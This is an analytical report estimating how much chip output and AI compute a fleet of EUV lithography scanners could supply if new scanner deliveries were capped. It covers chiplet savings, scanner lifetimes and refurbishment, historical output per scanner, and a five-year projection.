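The real design takes 53% fewer passes than the three large dies. Smaller dies cut the passes by 32%, through better yield and less waste at the wafer's edge, and moving the I/O dies to N6 cuts the remaining passes by 31%. The comparison covers only logic, because the package needs the same amount of HBM in every version.

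AMD's newer products save fewer EUV passes by using older nodes for supporting dies. The MI355X, from 2025, has compute dies on N3P but keeps its I/O dies on N6. In the MI455X, from 2026, AMD moved the compute dies to N2 and the cache and other supporting dies to N3P, which it says improved performance and energy efficiency. N3P takes about 19 EUV passes per wafer. The MI300X's I/O dies would have taken 0.38 passes per package on N3P before yield losses, about three times as many as on N6. If passes were scarce, designers could return to the older node for these dies, but the chips would use somewhat more energy.

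### What splitting a processor costs

Chiplets need extra circuits to exchange data, and the area these take up reduces the gain from splitting a die. If a designer splits an 8 cm² die in two and the links make each half 10% larger, the amount of working silicon still rises by 30% without redundancy. If redundancy protects half the area, it rises by 9%, and if redundancy protects 80%, it falls by 2%. *ChipletPart* (2025) includes this overhead among the factors that determine where to divide a system, and *CATCH* finds that the best chiplet size depends on the node and its defect density. Small dies are most useful on a new node, where defects are common.

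AMD has partly reversed its move to split processors into smaller dies. Tom's Hardware's *ISSCC 2026* (2026) reports that the MI355X has two large I/O dies instead of the MI300X's four. Using fewer dies let AMD remove circuits that had handled traffic between them and use the space for a wider data path, which saves power.

The links themselves use relatively little energy. An AMD presentation, *Enabling Heterogenous Integration Through Chiplet Architectures* (2024), gives about 0.2 to 0.3 picojoules per bit for one type of connection. At that rate, the 4.3 terabytes per second that can pass between the MI300X's four I/O dies would take 7 to 10 watts. By comparison, the whole MI355X draws up to 1,400 watts.

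Manufacturers test chiplets and package only those that work, but assembly still wastes some good dies because solder joints can fail and the interposer, the silicon base beneath the dies, can be faulty. A failed package also wastes any high-bandwidth memory (HBM) already attached. If each die has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, 89% of packages with 12 dies will work, compared with 97% of packages with three. New Kerala reports a yield of about 90% for EMIB-T, Intel's packaging technology.

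Link circuitry and assembly losses reduce the MI300X's advantage but don't remove it. If a tenth of its silicon is link circuitry that three large dies wouldn't need, the saving in passes falls from 53% to 45%. Including assembly losses lowers it to about 40%.

Packaging capacity is a separate limit, and AI chips already used most of it in 2025. The MI300 has more than 100 pieces of silicon, counting memory layers and blank supports, on an interposer 3.5 times the largest area that a scanner can expose at once. TSMC now makes packages 5.5 times that area and plans one 14 times that area for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. Stacking dies can save some of this space, but bonding them takes additional equipment and steps. The MI300X's stacked logic covers 1,480 mm² of the interposer, while three large dies side by side would cover 2,100 mm².

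More chiplets may also shorten a processor's working life, because the failure of one can disable the whole package. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model this effect in *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* and find that the average time to failure falls as the number of chiplets rises. Spare cores, connections or whole chiplets can compensate, but they take up silicon. Earlier failures wouldn't change how much compute fabs add each year, but they would reduce the total in use.

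Designers who still put most functions on large, advanced dies have the most to gain from splitting them into chiplets. Suppose cache and I/O take up 40% of the area on the 3 nm wafers in Patel's estimate, and would need 25% more area on N6. Moving them there would cut the EUV passes needed for the same circuits by about 27%, from 20 per wafer to 14.5. Since 3 nm logic accounts for 55% of all passes, the same EUV machines could then support about 18% more compute, or 13% if the links between chiplets made the remaining 3 nm dies 10% larger. Moving cache and I/O to the original 7 nm process, which uses no EUV, would raise the gain from 18% to 28%. The redesign would take years, and some caches must stay close to the cores to supply data fast enough.

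### Better designs and shorter numbers

Compute per wafer also rises, without any change in lithography, when engineers arrange circuits better or build them to calculate with fewer bits per number. In AMD's comparison, the MI300X's peak speed is 3.4 times that of the older MI250X for 16-bit numbers and 6.8 times for 8-bit integers. The second figure is higher because the MI250X runs both formats at the same speed, while the MI300X runs 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The MI455X reaches 5 petaFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, 20 with 8-bit and 40 with 4-bit.

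Comparing the MI300X with the MI355X gives an estimate of the gain from design alone. Tom's Hardware reports that the MI355X has 1.9 times the 8-bit computing speed, with compute dies of the same 110 mm² area. AMD doubled the work each core does per clock cycle, cut the number of active cores by 16% and raised the clock speed by 14%. Both speeds are for the same number format, so a change of format doesn't inflate the result.

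N3P takes about 36% more EUV passes per wafer than N5, which offsets its higher density. Dividing the 1.9-fold increase in compute per wafer by 1.36 leaves about 1.4 times as much compute per pass, from better design and higher clock speed. The two products came out about a year and a half apart, so compute per pass grew roughly 25% a year. Some of that growth came from drawing more power, and a single pair of chips is weak evidence for a trend.

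NVIDIA's figures give a wider range. SemiAnalysis puts Rubin's gains at 1.6 times in 16-bit formats and 3.5 times in shorter ones. After the same adjustment, the gains per EUV pass are about 1.2 and 2.6 times. Spread over roughly two years, that is growth of 9% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 60% a year in the shorter formats. The higher rate is unlikely to last, because 4-bit formats have little precision left to cut.

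A manufacturer can sometimes raise a chip's rated performance without changing the node. Cerebras' *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* rates the WSE-3 Turbo at 250 petaFLOPS, twice the company's figure for the original WSE-3, with the same area and number of transistors and active cores. Cerebras doesn't explain the difference, which could come from a faster clock, more power or a change in the arithmetic.

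Peak speed overstates the useful gain when a processor has to wait for data. The MI355X has 1.9 times the computing speed of the MI300X but only 1.5 times the memory bandwidth. For the MI455X, AMD raised the number of HBM stacks from eight to 12 and the memory capacity by half. Memory makers need EUV passes to produce that extra DRAM, so compute per logic wafer can grow faster than compute per EUV pass across all EUV machines.

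## Service life, refurbishment and retirement of scanners

Faster scanners, better resists and new chip designs would take years to raise output, and would help less if the scanners wore out first. The oldest EUV scanners in volume production are less than ten years old, so estimates of their service life rely mostly on older DUV machines.

### Accounting, economic and physical life

A scanner's accounting life is the period over which the owner spreads its purchase price in the accounts. Chipmakers commonly use five to eight years for production machinery. This period is a poor guide to when a machine stops working, and even a write-down can be temporary. TSMC's *2020 Annual Report* shows that in early 2019 the company reversed NT$301 million (about $10 million) of earlier losses on idle machinery because it had found a new use for the machines.

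A scanner's economic life ends when a newer machine would be worth more in the same floor space. At a dose of 60 mJ/cm², a new NXE:3800E exposes about 146 wafers per hour and an NXE:3400B about 66. An owner with room for both should buy the new machine and keep the old one. Replacing the old scanner makes sense only if extra cleanroom space would cost more than the old scanner's capacity is worth. The NXE:3400B has 45% of the new machine's capacity, which is worth about €135 million if the new machine costs €300 million. This threshold falls as newer models get faster, so 10 to 15 years is a reasonable guess for a scanner's economic life without a cap.

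A scanner's physical life ends when parts or expert support run out. ASML assumes a 20-year life when it estimates its products' emissions, though it cautions that EUV machines are too new to provide much evidence of how long they last. It plans to offer service and upgrades for both DUV and EUV scanners for more than 20 years.

A delivery cap would lengthen scanners' economic life because owners couldn't buy newer machines. Even a 3400B, with about 60% of the average scanner's throughput, would support about $9 billion of data centre construction a year on Patel's figures, far more than any plausible bill for parts and service. Owners have good reason to keep old scanners even without a cap. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that customers keep raising their forecasts of how many machines they will need.

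### How long DUV scanners have lasted

The longest record of scanner survival is for the PAS 5500, which ASML launched in 1991. *Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers, 2023) reports that about 1,800 are still in use, roughly 95% of the series. If the machines in the series are 25 years old on average, owners have retired about 0.2% of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of 300 EUV scanners would lose less than one a year. ASML also says that 95% of all the systems it sold in the last 30 years are still in use, but this is weaker evidence because many of those systems are fairly new.

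When a fab installs new scanners for its critical layers, it usually moves the older ones to less critical layers, as ASML's *Three decades of PAS 5500* explains. Micron did this with its PAS 5500s. It later sold its equipment for 200 mm wafers because the industry had moved to 300 mm, which the PAS 5500 can't handle.

About 200 TWINSCAN AT scanners from the early 2000s are still running, but ASML is preparing for the end of their support. Infineon's *Wafer Fabrication Equipment* lists an AT scanner for sale with only one of its two wafer stages working.

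EUV scanners may also age faster than DUV machines, because they work in a vacuum, use far more power and have a light source that sprays tin towards its own mirror.

### Parts that wear out

An EUV scanner depends on a steady supply of replacement parts. Droplet generators lasted an average of 700 hours in 2018, so a scanner that runs 90% of the time would need about 11 a year. It would also need about seven collectors a year if each were replaced after 46 days of operation. A fleet of 300 scanners would use about 3,400 generators and 2,100 collectors a year at those rates. Newer versions may last longer, and many of the replacements are probably repaired units, since ASML reuses 90% of the parts returned from customers and its own factories.

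Projection optics should need replacing much less often, but a failure would be harder to fix. If the optics in a 3600D failed after ASML stopped building that model, the repair might depend on spares held by Zeiss or mirrors from a scrapped machine.

Old DUV scanners become harder to maintain when suppliers stop making their electronic components. About ten years ago, ASML set up a programme to keep the PAS 5500 running until at least 2035, when the first machines will be 44 years old. Its engineers redesign critical electronics, reverse-engineer old parts and recover lost documentation, because the people who knew the machines best are retiring. When a supplier is about to end production, ASML can place one last large order. It also takes parts from machines that customers have shut down.

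### Refurbishment and resale

ASML has bought back PAS 5500s since 1997 and has refurbished and resold more than 600 systems in total. According to ASML's *Refurbished systems*, workers take each PAS apart into modules, then clean, inspect, repair and reassemble them to the original specification. The current range includes only DUV models, though Powers writes that ASML designed its EUV scanners to be easy to refurbish. The business is small. ASML sold 27 refurbished systems in 2025, and ASML (2026) reported selling 17 used ones in the first half of 2026.

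Refurbishment could create a loophole in a cap on scanner deliveries. If ASML bought back a worn 3400B and rebuilt it with mostly new modules, it would be close to a new scanner. The rule would have to state how much of a machine ASML could replace before the rebuilt scanner counted as a delivery.

A few EUV scanners have already come up for sale or lost their original purpose. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries had two installed when it abandoned its 7 nm process in August 2018. It planned to ask ASML how best to use them (Shilov and Cutress, 2018, *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development*). A reader's comment on AnandTech cites a later interview in which the chief executive said the company had sold one and returned the other to ASML for a reduced sum. This account is second-hand, but either outcome is plausible because few companies can use such a machine.

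A listing by the broker Moov, *ASML TWINSCAN NXE:3400B*, offers a used scanner but doesn't give its age or confirm that it works. No owner is publicly known to have scrapped a production EUV scanner or moved one permanently to research, though a company could do either without announcing it.

### Which layers the oldest scanners can print

The 27 scanners that ASML shipped before 2019 are about eight to ten years old in December 2026, and at 60 mJ/cm² they would supply about 5% of the fleet's throughput. The first was due to ship in March 2017, according to CDRinfo's *ASML 3400B Production Platform For EUVL Ready For Shipping* (2017). CDRinfo counted six shipped by the end of that September, and the other 21 followed over the next 15 months.

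Overlay errors between layers limit what scanners can print. The table gives the overlay specification for layers printed on different machines and the larger error expected on actual products, both from Maas and colleagues. The product figure for the 3400 models is an estimate that assumes the same ratio between the two errors as on the newer models. The nodes come from ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, except for the 3400B's, which come from the Moov listing.

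| Model | Overlay between machines | Overlay on products | Logic nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B and 3400C | 1.5 nm | about 2.3 nm | 7 and 5 nm |
| NXE:3600D | 1.1 nm | 1.7 nm | 5 and 3 nm |
| NXE:3800E | 0.9 nm | 1.4 nm | 2 nm |

Suppose a contact 13 nm wide has to land on a line 16 nm wide. A perfectly centred contact has 1.5 nm to spare on each side. If the product figures represent three standard deviations and the errors average zero, about 0.1% of contacts printed on a 3800E would extend past the edge of the line, compared with 0.8% on a 3600D and 5% on a 3400B. Not every such contact would fail, but some would come too close to the next line. A line 20 nm wide would leave a margin of 3.5 nm, and even on a 3400B the error would exceed that for fewer than ten contacts per million.

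Owners can exceed these limits somewhat. The best 3600Ds achieved 0.8 nm or less in acceptance tests, against a specification of 1.1 nm, so some older scanners may also be more accurate than specified. A fab can also print related layers on the same scanner to avoid differences between machines, although this makes scheduling harder.

The 3400B and 3400C together supply about 22% of the fleet's throughput at 60 mJ/cm². To keep these older machines fully used, fabs would need only about a fifth of their EUV passes to tolerate the machines' larger errors. Wafers at 5 nm and 4 nm and the coarser EUV layers of newer nodes could probably provide those passes.

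### A fleet of 300 with no replacements

The next table shows when the fleet would shrink if no scanners were delivered after the end of 2025 and every scanner had the same lifetime. It scales the estimated 327 scanners shipped by then down to 300. Each group's share of output is based on its models' throughput at 60 mJ/cm², without upgrades.

| Year shipped | Scanners | Share of output | Retired after 10 years | After 15 years | After 20 years |
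|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 25 | 5% | 2027–28 | 2032–33 | 2037–38 |
| 2019 | 24 | 6% | 2029 | 2034 | 2039 |
| 2020 | 29 | 8% | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
| 2021 | 39 | 11% | 2031 | 2036 | 2041 |
| 2022 | 50 | 16% | 2032 | 2037 | 2042 |
| 2023 | 49 | 16% | 2033 | 2038 | 2043 |
| 2024 | 40 | 18% | 2034 | 2039 | 2044 |
| 2025 | 44 | 20% | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 |

If scanners lasted 10 years, the fleet would lose 26% of its scanners but only 18% of its output by the end of 2030, because the oldest machines are the slowest. To keep total output steady, the output of the remaining scanners would have to rise by 6% in 2029, 9% in 2030, 16% in 2031 and 29% in 2032. Owners might manage the first two increases through upgrades and better resists, but probably not the last two.

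The same decline would begin in 2032 if scanners lasted 15 years, and in 2037 if they lasted 20. A cap is likely to push lifetimes towards 20 years or more, since owners would have strong reasons to repair old machines and ASML already plans to support them that long. Scanners would also fail at different ages, which would spread out the losses. If 2% of the remaining scanners failed each year, the fleet would shrink by about 18% in ten years.

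### If ASML could not sustain parts and service

These lifetimes depend on ASML and its suppliers, which would lose a large part of their business under a cap. EUV scanners brought in €11.6 billion of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales in 2025. Without those sales, ASML would still have had €21.1 billion from DUV machines, service and other products. At its average gross margin of 52.8%, that revenue would have left €11.1 billion after production costs, more than twice its research budget of €4.7 billion.

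ASML might keep supporting existing scanners even if all its machine sales collapsed. Service and upgrades brought in about €10.7 billion in the year to September 2026, or 27% of sales (quarterly figures from ASML, 2026, and Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, among others). At a similar margin, they would leave about €5.7 billion after production costs. ASML would probably have to cut its research on new models, but it could still afford to maintain old ones. It could also charge more, given how much each scanner is worth to its owner.

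Makers of projection optics and wafer stages rely far more on new scanners than makers of collectors and droplet generators do, so a cap would leave them in a weaker position. The existing fleet uses thousands of collectors and droplet generators a year, while the 85 or so Low-NA machines planned for 2027 would need only one set each. If the optics and stage makers closed their production lines or lost their specialists, restarting production could take years. ASML could reduce this risk by ordering extra parts before a cap began or by paying suppliers to keep the lines open.

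If the supply of parts failed, the effect would depend on which ones ran out. A scanner would slow down as its collector mirror dimmed without a replacement, but it would stop without a working droplet generator. Because each generator lasts 700 hours, much of the fleet would be idle about a month after the spares ran out.

Owners would have more time if only long-lasting parts became unavailable, because they could take those parts from other scanners. If 5% of scanners broke down each year and needed a part that was no longer made, the fleet would shrink by 5% a year without spares. If one broken scanner could supply the parts to repair four others, the fleet would shrink by only 1% a year. Reusing parts works best when different parts fail in different machines. If the same component wore out across a whole model, as might happen with the 3600D's optics, there would soon be too few good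 ones left.

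## Output per installed scanner since 2019

Scanner owners have used most of these methods for years, and ASML has published enough data to show the methods' combined effect between 2019 and early 2023.

### Passes per scanner from 2019 to early 2023

Maas and colleagues give the total number of wafers exposed on EUV scanners by the end of each year from 2018 to 2022 and by March 2023. The table shows each period's increase divided by the average number of scanners, taken as the midpoint between the totals shipped by the start and end of the period.

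| Period | Total at end (millions) | Added in period (millions) | Average scanners | Passes per scanner per year | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To end of 2018 | 4 | – | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 10 | 6 | 40 | 150,000 | 410 |
| 2020 | 26 | 16 | 69 | 232,000 | 640 |
| 2021 | 59 | 33 | 106 | 311,000 | 850 |
| 2022 | 111 | 52 | 154 | 338,000 | 930 |
| January–March 2023 | 124 | 13 | 186 | 284,000 (annual rate) | 780 |

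The chart almost certainly counts passes through a scanner, so a wafer with 14 EUV layers appears 14 times. The world's fabs can't have finished 52 million wafers with EUV layers in 2022. TSMC made only about 12 million wafers of all kinds in 2019, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMSL*.

Output per scanner grew about 2.25-fold between 2019 and 2022, or 31% a year. ASML rounds its totals to the nearest million, so the 2019 figure could be between 125,000 and 175,000 passes per scanner. The true growth was therefore between 1.9-fold and 2.8-fold.

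Growth also slowed, from 55% in 2020 to 34% in 2021 and 8% in 2022. SemiWiki reports about 70 million wafers in total by the end of March 2022. That works out to about 930 passes per scanner per day in the first quarter and 950 over the rest of the year, so output per scanner was nearly flat during 2022.

Output per installed scanner fell by 16% in early 2023, most likely because fabs had fewer wafers to print. The investor presentations in ASML's *Form 6-K* (2024) describe 2023 as a market downturn. Breakdowns don't explain the drop, since the same presentations show average availability of 90% at the end of 2022 and 93% a year later.

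Figures for single quarters are less reliable. According to Chen's summary of an ASML talk, output was about 11 million wafers in the second quarter of 2021. That would be 1,250 passes per scanner per day, which would leave an average of only 760 for the other three quarters of that year.

ASML doesn't appear to have published a total for Low-NA scanners since March 2023. Later totals, such as the one TrendForce reported in 2026, cover only High-NA machines.

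### TSMC's figures for 2019 to 2023

TSMC has published its own comparison, reported by Shilov (2024), in *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*.

| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative scanners | 1 | 10 |
| EUV wafer output | 1 | 30 |
| Wafers per scanner per day | 1 | 2 |
| Share of the world's EUV scanners | 42% | 56% |

Ten times as many scanners, each exposing twice as many wafers a day, should produce 20 times as many wafers, not 30. Rounding could just about explain the difference. If the number of scanners had grown 10.4-fold and the daily wafers per scanner 2.4-fold, output would have grown 25-fold, which TSMC might have rounded up to 30.

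The starting date is more likely to be the problem. TSMC had 130 scanners in mid-2024. A tenth of that is 13, which is 42% of the 31 scanners ASML had shipped by the end of March 2019, so TSMC's count seems to start early that year. A 42% share at the end of 2019 would have been 22 scanners, and growth from there to mid-2024 would be only about sixfold.

The gap widens if each scanner is counted only from the date it arrived. TSMC would then have had about 17 scanners on average during 2019 and 116 during 2023, a sevenfold increase. If daily output per scanner also doubled, annual output would have grown 14-fold.

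A 30-fold increase in TSMC's annual passes is also hard to reconcile with ASML's totals. TSMC made 2.5 million passes in 2019 if its share of the world's passes matched its 42% share of scanners. Thirty times that is 76 million, but all the world's scanners together were making only 52 million passes a year in early 2023.

The figures fit much better if TSMC's wafer count is cumulative, like its scanner count. AnandTech reported in 2020 that TSMC had produced about 60% of all EUV wafers to date, and *TSMC Shares Major EUV Chipmaking Lead and Plans For 2nm Production Plant* (Zafar) gives 65% for 2021. If the pace of early 2023 continued, the world total reached about 163 million wafers by the end of that year, of which TSMC's 65% was about 106 million. A thirtieth of that is 3.5 million, which at a 60% share implies a world total of 5.9 million, a level reached around the middle of 2019.

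Alternatively, TSMC may have left test wafers out of its 2019 figure, which would make the starting point very low. Either way, the 30-fold increase doesn't show that each scanner's output tripled. The doubling of daily output per scanner is the better guide, and it agrees with ASML's totals, which rose by a factor of 1.9 to 2.25.

TSMC also gets more from its scanners than other owners do. In 2021 it had half of the world's scanners and made 65% of the passes, which implies about 405,000 passes per scanner at TSMC and 218,000 elsewhere. Some of the other scanners had not yet been installed, and AnandTech suggested in 2020 that Intel might be using its scanners only for early testing.

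### What caused the growth

TSMC credits its doubled output per scanner to changes in exposure dose and photoresist, but according to Tom's Hardware, the company hasn't disclosed the details. Based on ASML's data, newer models and better availability appear to account for about half of the growth in output per scanner across the world's fleet.

Scanner availability averaged 64% at the end of 2018 and 82% at the end of 2019, or about 73% over 2019. In 2022 it rose from 87% to 90%, an average of 88.5%. The increase from 73% to 88.5% would alone have raised output per scanner by 21%.

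Newer models raised output per scanner by about as much. Nearly all the scanners in use in 2019 were 3400Bs, rated at 112 wafers per hour. In 2022 the fleet averaged roughly 40 3400Bs, 60 3400Cs and 54 3600Ds. Their average rating was 138 wafers per hour, which is 23% higher, or about 30% higher at a dose of 60 mJ/cm².

The effect of field upgrades is harder to measure. ASML's 2024 presentation confirms which model each upgrade package was for, with ratings of 137 wafers per hour for the upgraded 3400B and 145 for the upgraded 3400C, but it doesn't give the number of machines that had the packages by 2022. If no machines had them, and the 3400Bs already ran at 112 wafers per hour throughout 2019, upgrades added nothing. If the 3400Bs started at 94 wafers per hour and every older machine had its package by 2022, upgrades added 28%. A middle estimate is 13%.

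Installation delays also make the growth in output per scanner look larger. AnandTech reports that a new EUV scanner can take up to six months to install and calibrate. The fleet almost doubled in 2019, so a large share of the scanners had only just arrived, but by 2022 that share was smaller. Installation delays account for about 10% of the growth if installation takes three months, and about 21% if it takes six.

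| Cause | Estimated effect, 2019 to 2022 | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models | × 1.23 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Better availability | × 1.21 | about 1.2 |
| Field upgrades | × 1.13 | 1.0–1.28 |
| Smaller share of scanners still being installed | × 1.10 | 1.0–1.21 |
| Dose, resist, pellicles and fuller use | × 1.22 (remainder) | 1.0–1.5 |
| Total | × 2.25 | 1.9–2.8 |

The last cause's contribution is whatever remains after subtracting the others, so it includes all their errors. It is also a net figure, because fabs moved to finer features over these years. Finer features usually need higher doses, which would have hidden some of the benefit of better resists.

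The same method gives a similar result for TSMC. If its fleet resembled the world's, better availability and newer models would have raised output per scanner by about 60% between 2019 and 2023. For output per scanner to double, all other changes, including those in dose and resist that TSMC emphasizes, would have had to raise it by only another 25%.

### Why a frozen fleet would grow more slowly

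Output per scanner grew by 31% a year between 2019 and 2022, but would have grown by 22% without the gain from newer models. A cap on scanner deliveries would stop that gain.

Availability can't rise by another fifth either. It had reached 93.5% by the third quarter of 2024, slightly above the range estimated earlier for the Low-NA fleet, and ASML was aiming for 95%, a 1.6% increase. New models helped raise availability too. SemiWiki reported in 2022 that the 3600D was available about 93% of the time, compared with a little under 90% for the whole fleet.

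Under a cap, installing the scanners already delivered would raise output only once, because no more would follow. If ASML ships 65 scanners a year and each takes three months to install, about 16 are being installed at any time. These would come into use within months and add 4 to 5% to the working fleet.

With all three removed, the remaining sources of growth are field upgrades, changes to dose, resist and pellicles, and fuller use of the scanners. Together they raised output per scanner by about 38% in three years, or 11% a year. Part of that growth came from fuller use, which owners couldn't keep increasing indefinitely.

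The slowdown in 2022 supports the same conclusion. Newer models raised the fleet's average rating by about 6% that year, and better availability added 3 to 4%. Together, these gains slightly exceeded the 8% increase in output per scanner. Upgrades and better resists may also have helped, but weaker demand or higher doses must have offset their effect.

New machines have remained important since then. In mid-2025, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, ASML expected its advanced customers to buy about as many EUV scanners as in 2024 but add about 30% more capacity, because the 3800E was faster.

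### How Patel's estimate compares with the record

Patel's assumptions imply 591,300 passes per scanner per year in 2026, 75% more than the 2022 average. The fleet exposed about 44 wafers per available hour in 2022, and Patel assumes 75 for 2026.

In *Assessing EUV Wafer Output*, Chen (2023) calculated that scanners averaged 904 wafers per day in the latest quarter covered, far below ASML's ratings. Chen offered two main explanations. The scanners may have run at 120 wafers per hour or more but sat idle over 60% of the time, or they may have been busy but averaged fewer than 40 wafers per hour, perhaps because of very high exposure doses.

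The truth is probably in between. At a dose of 60 mJ/cm², the 2022 fleet would have averaged about 86 wafers per hour, or 68 after losses from pellicles and dim collectors. To reach that year's output, scanners would have had to expose wafers 57% of the time, or 64% if each new machine took three months to install. This is close to the 67% estimated earlier for the period before the shortage.

ASML's 2024 presentation supports the idea that doses are well above the rated 30 mJ/cm². It lists Low-NA doses of 63 to 73 mJ/cm² for contact holes in DRAM. It also shows how slow the hardest layers can be:

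| Low-NA layer | Dose | ASML's figure (wafers per hour) | 3800E formula with 8 seconds of overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic vias, 18 nm wide | 250 mJ/cm² | 52 | 46 |
| DRAM holes, 15 nm wide | 148 mJ/cm² | 22 | 19 |

The DRAM layer is slower despite its lower dose because the scanner can use only 23% of its light. Printing such small holes requires light from a narrow set of angles, and the rest is wasted. ASML chose these examples to show the advantages of High-NA, so they aren't typical, but a few layers like these would considerably lower a fab's average throughput. The examples also show that the throughput formula works reasonably well even at extreme doses.

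Between 2022 and the end of 2025, newer models raised the fleet's average rating from 138 to 166 wafers per hour, and availability rose from 88.5% to about 93.5%. If nothing else changed, scaling the 2022 average output per scanner by these two gains gives a rough estimate of about 430,000 passes per scanner per year at the end of 2025.

Scanners are probably busier now than in 2022. ASML reported higher utilization at certain customers in 2024, before the current shortage. If production time has risen from 67% to 79% of all hours, as assumed earlier for the start of a cap, the average scanner would make about 510,000 passes. Running the fleet as hard as possible would raise that to about 540,000, and known upgrades could add the remaining 9 or 10% needed to match Patel's figure.

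Patel's figure therefore looks more like the output of a fully used and upgraded fleet than that of a typical one. Chen's later estimate for SK hynix is even lower, at about 300,000 passes per scanner per year. But it describes one memory maker's expansion plans, and TSMC has usually used its scanners more intensively than other owners.

Kandek (2026), who repeats Patel's figures, puts the number of scanners in use at 300. At 591,300 passes each, they would make 177 million passes a year, 3.4 times the 2022 total. At 430,000 each, they would make 129 million.

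Expected growth under a cap also depends on the starting point. If scanners now average 510,000 passes, owners could gain 16% just by reaching the 591,300 that Patel assumes. If the average is already 591,300, owners have made much of the gain available from busier schedules and existing upgrades, and a forecast that starts from that figure shouldn't add it again.

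## How fast output could grow with a frozen fleet

Suppose that deliveries of EUV scanners stop at the end of 2026. The projection below covers the next five years and is this report's own calculation, based on the evidence for each source of growth. It includes the estimated 320 or so scanners in the fleet at the end of 2025 and the 65 Low-NA machines due in 2026, but excludes the few High-NA scanners. Owners are still installing about 16 of the 2026 machines when deliveries stop.

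### Growth in wafer passes

At Patel's 75 wafers per hour, an average pass takes 48 seconds. About 33 of those go to exposure, including the light lost to pellicles and dim collectors. The other 15 go to moving between fields, handling wafers, changing masks and waiting for the next batch. Brighter sources, faster resists and clearer pellicles shorten only the 33 seconds:

wafers per hour = 3,600 ÷ (15 + 33 × light needed ÷ light supplied)

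Both light terms equal 1 at the freeze. The table gives the changes after five years.

| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light supplied (source upgrades) | +10% | +25% | +60% |
| Light needed (resists and pellicles) | no change | −7% | −15% |
| Resulting wafers per hour | × 1.07 | × 1.21 | × 1.48 |
| Production hours | × 1.02 | × 1.08 | × 1.15 |
| Scanners delivered but not yet running | × 1.04 | × 1.05 | × 1.09 |
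| Retirements | × 0.90 | × 0.96 | × 0.99 |
| **Wafer passes** | **× 1.02** | **× 1.32** | **× 1.84** |

Known upgrade packages would supply about 14% more light on average if owners have already upgraded their 3400Bs and 3400Cs. The central case adds some of the new upgrades that ASML plans for 2027 and 2028. The high case needs sources of about 400 to 530 watts on the older models and 800 watts on the 3800E, so it depends on retrofits that ASML hasn't confirmed.

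Resists and pellicles could together cut the light needed by about 15%. The central case assumes that finer features use up half of this saving, and the low case assumes they use up all of it.

In the central case, wafers per hour rise by 21%. Multiplying the gains from supplying more light and needing less of it would give 34%, but 15 seconds of each pass stay fixed.

The low case assumes that production hours grow only because availability rises from 93.5% to ASML's target of 95%. The central and high cases also assume that fabs recover some idle time, but less than the 10% and 18% estimated earlier, because upgrades require downtime and Patel's 75 wafers per hour may already include some waiting.

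Retirements remove 2% of scanners a year in the low case and 1%, mostly slow old machines, in the central case. The high case uses the historical retirement rate of ASML's PAS 5500 scanners, about 0.2% a year.

The central estimate of 32% growth works out to 5.7% a year, about half the rate that comparable improvements achieved between 2019 and 2022. The percentage also depends on how heavily owners use their scanners at the start. At 510,000 passes per scanner, the working fleet would start at 188 million passes a year and reach about 248 million. If the average is already Patel's 591,300, the fleet starts at 218 million, but owners have already used the extra hours and the known upgrades. Growth would then be only about 15%, though final output would be almost the same, at 251 million.

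### From passes to wafers and compute

Output of finished wafers can grow faster or more slowly than the number of EUV passes, because the passes needed per wafer can change. The low case assumes that DRAM rises from about five EUV passes per wafer to seven, the bottom of ASML's forecast for 2030. For the mix of logic and memory wafers in Patel's gigawatt, that would raise the average number of passes per wafer by 19%. The central case keeps passes per wafer constant. In the high case, memory makers replace two EUV layers with DUV, which saves 17% of all passes.

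A freeze would also rule out most of the savings from High-NA scanners. Samsung, like TSMC, plans to use them in volume production, starting in 2028 according to ASML, but the freeze would stop deliveries to both companies.

How much compute a frozen fleet can produce depends on how many EUV passes the chips need. Making the chips for a gigawatt of Rubin systems takes 2 million passes. The next table starts from that figure and shows how many passes the same amount of compute would take after five years.

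| Passes for the same compute (millions) | At the freeze | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, after yield and chiplet gains | 1.19 | 1.16 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| DRAM | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Total | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.80 | 1.30 |
| Total with better chip designs as well | – | 1.56 | 1.30 | 0.74 |

Yield gains are 3% in the low case, 5% in the central case and 8% in the high case. Moving cache and input/output circuits to N6 saves 27% of the passes for 3 nm logic in the high case, half of that in the central case and nothing in the low case. The last row adds annual growth in compute per logic pass of 9%, 15% and 25%. The lowest rate comes from NVIDIA's 16-bit figures and the highest from AMD's 8-bit figures, which partly reflect higher power use. None of the three rates includes gains from switching to number formats with fewer bits.

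In the low case, DRAM needs the same total number of EUV passes as at the freeze, even though each wafer takes more passes. Memory makers would have little reason to add scarce EUV layers unless each wafer stored correspondingly more data.

| Output five years after the freeze | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer passes | × 1.02 | × 1.32 | × 1.84 |
| Finished wafers, same mix | × 0.86 | × 1.32 | × 2.2 |
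| Compute, with yield and chiplet gains only | × 1.04 | × 1.47 | × 2.8 |
| Compute, with better chip designs as well | × 1.31 | × 2.0 | × 5.0 |

In the central case, the compute that fabs add each year doubles over the five years, while passes rise by a third. Better designs account for most of the difference. They double the compute from each logic pass, but the number of passes for a given amount of compute falls by only 35% because the DRAM still has to be printed.

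### Which gains come first

Some of the growth would come within weeks, because ASML already offers every 3800E owner the upgrade to 230 wafers per hour. Owners could also schedule wafers more tightly and finish installing the last scanners within months.

New light-source parts, resists and pellicles would take one to three years to spread through the fleet. ASML has to build the parts and schedule downtime for each machine, and fabs have to test a new resist layer by layer. Splitting a processor into chiplets or moving its cache to an older node would take two to four years, though designs already under way would reach production sooner.

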